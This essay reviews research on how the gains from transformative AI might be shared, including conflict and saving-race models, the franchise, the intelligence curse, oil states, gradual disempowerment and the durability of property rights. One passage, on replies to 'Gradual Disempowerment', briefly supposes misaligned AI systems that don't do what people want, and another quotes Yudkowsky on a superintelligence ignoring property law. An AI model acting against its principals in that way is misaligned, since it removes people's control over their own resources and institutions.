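In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2024) argues that people have less reason to fight over shares when they expect vast growth. One side can gain only at the other's expense if the total is fixed, but both can become far richer if it could soon grow 1,000-fold. The difference between getting half and 90 percent of the new total then seems small compared with how much either share exceeds today's resources.

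Logarithmic utility alone does not give this result. Moving from 50 to 90 percent multiplies a side's resources by 1.8 whether the total is large or small, so the gain in utility is the same. Drexler concedes this in a footnote, but replies that someone living on 100,000 dollars a year would care much more about doubling that than about getting 200 million instead of 100 million.

The risk of conflict, which he also discusses, supports the argument more strongly. Suppose two sides each hold half of today's total. If they cooperate, the total grows and each keeps half. If one tries to seize 90 percent of the larger total, it either succeeds or starts a conflict that prevents the growth and leaves both with what they have now. The table shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile.

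| What the side values | Total could grow 1.5 times | Total could grow 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of its resources | 41% | 92% |
| Each extra unit equally | 29% | 56% |
| Only its fraction of the total | Any chance | Any chance |

A side with logarithmic utility becomes very cautious as the prize grows, because it would be risking a fortune for a somewhat larger fortune. A side that values every unit equally never needs much better than even odds, however large the total. A side that cares only about its fraction has no reason to hold back, since failure leaves it with the half it already had. (A war that destroyed existing resources or cost the loser its half would deter everyone more.)

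Some people have aims that can never be fully satisfied, such as Trammell's utilitarian philanthropist, who always wants to create more happy minds. His essay for Forethought also describes people competing for status through wealth itself. Rich people already buy sports teams, racehorses and newspapers partly for the prestige of owning them, and in the purest case they compete for places on a list of the wealthiest. People who compete this way save more than others, so they could come to own most resources and still want more, even if most people's wants were easy to satisfy.

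Drexler accepts that a desire for status limits his argument, though he notes that everyone could live very well even if wealth stayed as unequal as it is now. He considers the desire for power over others a harder problem.

### Fighting after the growth

Even people whose wants can be fully satisfied may have little reason to cooperate once most of the growth has already happened. *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) models two people who own shares of a common total. In each round, each person either adds a fixed amount to the total or tries to take a fixed fraction of it from the other. If both try to take, neither succeeds and the total doesn't grow.

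For example, suppose two parties each own half of the total, a contribution adds 1 unit, and a successful grab moves a sixteenth of the total from one party to the other. Contributing earns the contributor half a unit. When the total is 4 units, grabbing is worth about 0.3 units, so both contribute. When the total is 16, grabbing is worth about 1.1 units, so both try to grab and growth stops. The switch comes once the total passes 7 units. Patience doesn't help, because a party that grabs risks losing only the gains from future cooperation, which are no larger than before, while the amount worth grabbing keeps increasing.

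The person with the smaller share stops cooperating first, because they receive less of what they add to the total. This is a practical reason to worry about very small shares. A group that receives 0.1 percent of the total gets a thousandth of whatever it adds.

Logarithmic utility would not change the choice in any one round, since both options have certain outcomes and more is still better. Delgado-Vega and Lee reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Drexler mainly because growth in their model comes in small, fixed steps, so a fight never puts much at risk, whereas in Drexler's case the thousandfold gain is still to come. If contributions instead raised the total by a fixed percentage, as reinvestment does in a fully automated economy, contributing and grabbing would both become more valuable as the total grew, so a larger total would not make grabbing more tempting. The temptation would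 return if growth eventually ran into physical limits. Two sides that want to share the gains from AI therefore have the most reason to agree, and to make the agreement hard to undo, before the growth happens.

### The race to save

Competition for shares can make everyone worse off in absolute terms, even without any fighting. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that start with equal wealth, have logarithmic utility, and care only about their own consumption. They know that AI may replace all human labour, but they don't know when. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year, and the income that used to go to workers goes to whoever controls the AI systems doing their jobs.

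The amount of AI labour a household gets depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the baseline, a household with 10 percent more wealth than average gets 10 percent more AI labour. Labour earns 64 percent of income in the model, so each household has a strong reason to save more than the others. But they all do this, so they end up with the equal shares they would have had anyway. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if they could agree to save only as much as expected growth justifies.

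In the simulations, households begin by saving around 80 percent of output. Without the race, they would at first consume more than the economy produces, since they expect to be much richer later. One-year interest rates start at 10 to 16 percent, depending on when people expect the technology, compared with about 3 percent without the race. Making AI labour depend more steeply on wealth raises these rates only slightly, to between 11 and 19 percent even if 10 percent more wealth brings 46 percent more AI labour.

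Maresca calls the saving rates extreme, and they depend on the strong assumption that the total amount of AI labour is fixed. A household can therefore get more only by leaving less for others. If savings paid for additional chips and robots, much of the extra saving would create new resources instead of competing for existing ones. The households in the model are also identical. In a real population, the rich could save far more than people who need most of their income to live on. The race to save would then change households' shares of AI labour as well as wasting consumption.

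"Worse off" here means worse off than if the households had agreed to save less. At 30 percent growth a year, productivity multiplies almost fourteenfold in ten years, so they would soon be much richer than today. They try to outsave each other even though they have the logarithmic preferences in Drexler's argument and could expect a thousandfold gain in about 26 years. Trying to outsave a neighbour doesn't put that gain at risk, so the danger that discourages fighting doesn't discourage saving.

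## When economic shares become political power

An agreement to share the gains from AI protects only people who can enforce it. In the ten-person economy, AI raises each worker's income from 6.7 to 10, although the workers' share of the total halves. Suppose machines then take over the remaining work, so wages fall to almost nothing and the nine workers live on whatever the owner or a government pays them. The economy could easily afford to keep paying them 10 each. But they would also have lost the bargaining power their work gave them, so they may have no way to insist on those payments.

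The argument that people could lose out like this starts from the historical claim that rulers gave ordinary people votes, schools and pensions partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did the work, generated the revenue and fought the wars, rulers would lose that reason to share. The evidence for the historical claim is real but mixed. What rulers would do if they no longer needed people is mostly conjecture, and the closest test is how oil-rich states treat their citizens.

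### Why rulers shared power

Nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elites did this to prevent revolution. They could have offered people money instead, but they could also have stopped paying once the threat had passed. Extending the vote made the promise of future redistribution credible because it changed who set taxes.

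Their model applies to the ten-person economy after AI, in which each worker has 10 and the owner has 210. Suppose people would hide their income from any tax above 25 percent. If the workers could vote, they would set the tax at 25 percent, split the revenue equally among all ten people and have 15 each. A revolution would let them take everything, but if the fighting destroyed 60 percent of the economy, they would have about 13 each. They would therefore prefer revolution to the status quo, but the vote to either.

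The owner could instead keep power and pay the same transfer only in years when the workers are organised enough to revolt. If the workers discount the future by about 5 percent a year, these transfers satisfy them only if they can revolt in at least 65 percent of years. Otherwise the owner has to give them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state instead of extending the vote.

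AI would affect this bargain in two opposite ways. If the workers had 1 each instead of 10, they would gain from a revolution even if it destroyed 96 percent of the economy. But if the owner's machines could stop any revolt, the owner would not have to offer anything. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. Whether that is true is the main uncertainty for countries that are already democracies.

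Some of the history fits. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, after two big extensions of the vote, although the First World War also pushed them up. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. But it also notes that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform.

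According to the evidence reviewed in *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), rulers both feared their people and needed them. Most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments wanted willing soldiers. Governments also needed taxes to pay for the wars, and taxpayers asked for votes in return. Employers' need for educated workers is a weaker explanation, because the benefits of schooling took decades to appear and no single factory owner gained much from them.

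Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt drove democratization, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, since an unarmed crowd can bring down a government if the soldiers refuse to shoot. Governments might lose that constraint if machines replaced soldiers.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020), which examines every democratisation since 1800. Theories in which rulers deliberately choose to share power help explain at most about a third of them. In more than two thirds, rulers made mistakes while trying to prevent democracy. So economic need explains less of democracy's rise than the argument suggests. This is only partly reassuring, because AI could help rulers make fewer mistakes. Von Knebel expects AI to help autocracies process large amounts of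 information centrally, which they have been bad at.

### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government that gets its revenue from oil gains little from educating its citizens, since it doesn't need to tax their earnings. Economists call the poor record of such countries the resource curse. Under the intelligence curse, states and companies that earn their money from AI would lose the same incentive.

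Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Company taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to depend as heavily on taxes from AI companies as Norway and Saudi Arabia do on oil, that would be a sign that the curse had begun.

They expect this effect to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil states still need people to run ministries and armies, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could staff both, and it would not run out. A country that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens might also fall behind one that reinvested everything. A preference for human work would not necessarily help, since parents who want a human teacher for their children still need somebody to pay for the school.

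If machines can do every job, rulers by definition don't need human workers. But full automation is still a forecast, and during a partial transition governments would depend on whoever did the remaining work. We can test the further claim that rulers stop looking after people they don't need by studying countries that already rely on income from natural resources.

### What oil states suggest

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both came to earn slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources.

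| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. They expect oil-rich rulers to keep the money within a small circle unless a credible threat of revolt makes it safer to spend some of it on the public, as happened in Oman. A comparison of two countries can't prove this, but it does show that a government that can afford clinics, as Equatorial Guinea's could, won't necessarily provide them. Similarly, the transfer needed to maintain workers' income in a fast-growing AI economy may be a small share of GDP, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay it.

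Norway's government looks after its citizens even though it doesn't fear a revolt. Its oil fund is worth over 1.7 trillion dollars, or more than 300,000 dollars per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns that other countries may find Norway's example hard to copy, because it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials and working courts before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti also found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

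Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil revenue, which is the best evidence that today's democracies could survive an AI transition. However, its government gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil, so it has always needed its taxpayers. Norway is a good test of partial independence from taxpayers, but nobody has observed a democracy whose government was completely independent of them.

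Drago and Laine don't think autocracies would follow Oman's example. Automated surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts hopeless, and a ruler who had bought off the public could always go back to repression. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly write in later work that redistribution without democracy is easy to reverse once the threat of revolt subsides.

### Losing influence without a takeover

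People could also lose their influence without any ruler deciding to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people steer the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without people. As AI takes over more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

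Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. People who are only relatively disempowered might live better than today but have too few resources to influence what happens. People who are absolutely disempowered could no longer count on meeting their basic needs. A basic income would replace lost wages, but it would also make people depend on the state just as the state needed them less. If the state then withdrew that support, relative disempowerment could become absolute.

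*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, objects that these paths still rely on misaligned AI, meaning systems that don't do what people want. This objection is more reassuring for humanity as a whole than for people without capital, because AI systems that obeyed their owners perfectly could still leave everyone else with nothing.

### Power without work

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They argue that as long as democracy lasts, the shift from labour to capital should make redistribution easier, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. Voters also tend to see inherited capital income as less deserved than wages, so governments might be able to equalise it without setting a precedent for violating other personal rights.

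Trammell and Patel also consider the worry that democracy won't last, citing Ben Garfinkel (2021) for the claim that when the masses lose their economic power, they will lose their political power too. They answer that power can come from being able to disrupt as well as from being needed for production. AI may spread the ability to cause harm widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They compare power to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. When work became less physical, people had to go to the gym to stay fit. Societies might likewise have to spread power deliberately once it no longer comes with a job.

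They want people to have enough disruptive power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. This balance looks very hard to strike. Suppose a million people could each start a pandemic, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. The chance of at least one pandemic in a year would be 63 percent. Milder forms of disruption are safer, but governments can suppress them more easily.

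Disruptive power may also end up with a few specialists who need not share the majority's aims. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that governments may find mass protests easy to ignore while individual hackers and saboteurs can still do great damage. Voting, by contrast, gives every adult the same small amount of power.

Sharing ownership seems more promising. Trammell and Patel favour redistributing capital itself, not just the income from it, because this would keep power as well as money widely spread. A government can cut a payment in its next budget, but taking back shares from millions of owners would probably provoke more resistance.

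Huang and Manning argue for sharing ownership early on political grounds, because owners may be too powerful to tax by the time most voters want to tax them. They also warn of "no representation without taxation", because a government that pays its citizens instead of taxing them has less reason to listen to them.

Von Knebel describes a theory that elites fear voters less when they can easily move their capital, because governments can't tax it heavily without driving it abroad. Von Knebel worries that AI wealth will be harder to move, like oil, which would give its owners more reason to oppose democracy. Trammell and Patel expect robot factories to be easier to move than today's capital. If they are right, democracy might survive partly because voters could do little to redistribute wealth.

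### Who enforces property rights?

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), by Jan Kulveit, criticises the assumptions behind such arguments and names the essay by Trammell and Patel as a target. Most economic models take property rights as given. Kulveit writes that in practice a property right is often an entry in a database, which matters only if a state is able and willing to enforce it. Ownership can change quickly when power does, as it did under communist and colonial governments, among others.

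He also questions whether people's preferences would remain their own. Parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants, often just by pointing out consequences, and advanced AI might be able to do the same with adults. If so, elections could continue while the systems that informed voters largely determined the results. This would weaken Trammell and Patel's first reply, which relies on voters recognising their own interests.

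To illustrate the danger of unstated assumptions, Kulveit considers a forecast that depends on ten of them. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the forecast has only a 0.6 percent chance of holding. That calculation works only if the assumptions are independent, but a stable government would make several of them more likely at once. Trammell and Patel also state some of their conditions, including that democracy lasts, and they mention that a robotic army could help an elite suppress revolts. Kulveit gives good reasons to doubt that those conditions will hold, but he doesn't directly answer the claim that people could have power without working.

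If property rights did not survive the transition to advanced AI, today's shareholders could lose their wealth too. Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to control a superintelligence with waving an ownership card written in crayon at the sea. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* says that the survival of property rights isn't obvious but is worth considering as one scenario among many.

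### Would the first distribution last?

If property rights survive, the distribution of wealth when machines take over could last far longer than earlier ones did. Knowing who was rich a thousand years ago hardly helps predict who is rich now. Fortunes faded partly because people were the most valuable resource, and a rich family could not ensure that the next generation's most talented people would work for it.

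Suppose a family starts with 100 times the average wealth, and each generation keeps half of the previous generation's advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale. The children have 10 times the average and the grandchildren about 3 times. After four generations, the family is only a third richer than average. If each generation kept 95 percent of the advantage, the family would still have 43 times the average after four generations. If each kept all of it, the family would always have 100 times the average.

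The chapter *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* in *The Intelligence Curse* argues that advanced AI could push societies towards that last case. Today, a start-up can beat a much richer company because money alone doesn't easily buy the best people. AI talent could be copied for anyone able to pay for the chips, so starting a company would no longer be a way for a poor person to become rich. If everyone also had equally good AI investment advice and saved at the same rate, all fortunes would grow equally fast and nobody's share would change.

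Households could avoid poverty even if their shares of total wealth stayed fixed. If the total grew a thousandfold, a household with any wealth would become a thousand times richer. But the quarter of Americans with no wealth would gain nothing from this growth without transfers.

The claim that wealth shares would become permanent is conjecture, because all the evidence on how long fortunes last comes from economies that needed people. The transition would raise the value of some assets much more than others, so today's distribution may not be the one that lasts. Later, if land and raw materials became the main limit on production, income would shift from the owners of machines to the owners of those resources.

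A reply to *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* on the blog Astral Codex Ten raises more radical possibilities. Property might lose its meaning, or a superintelligence that cared about everyone might equalize wealth. The commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* thinks companies are more likely to build AI that follows the companies' written instructions, which would not tell it to redistribute everything.

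Voters could also limit inequality through taxes, if they kept enough power to do so. Trammell and Patel point out that a permanent cap on the ratio between the highest income and the median could eventually leave most of the wealth to whoever had the most children. Today, parents with more children leave less to each, but under a strict cap, having more children would lower a family's relative position much less. Suppose every child received the same endowment, and a group that made up 1 percent of the population had three children per couple while everyone else had two. After ten generations, that group would make up 37 percent of the population and own about the same share of the wealth.
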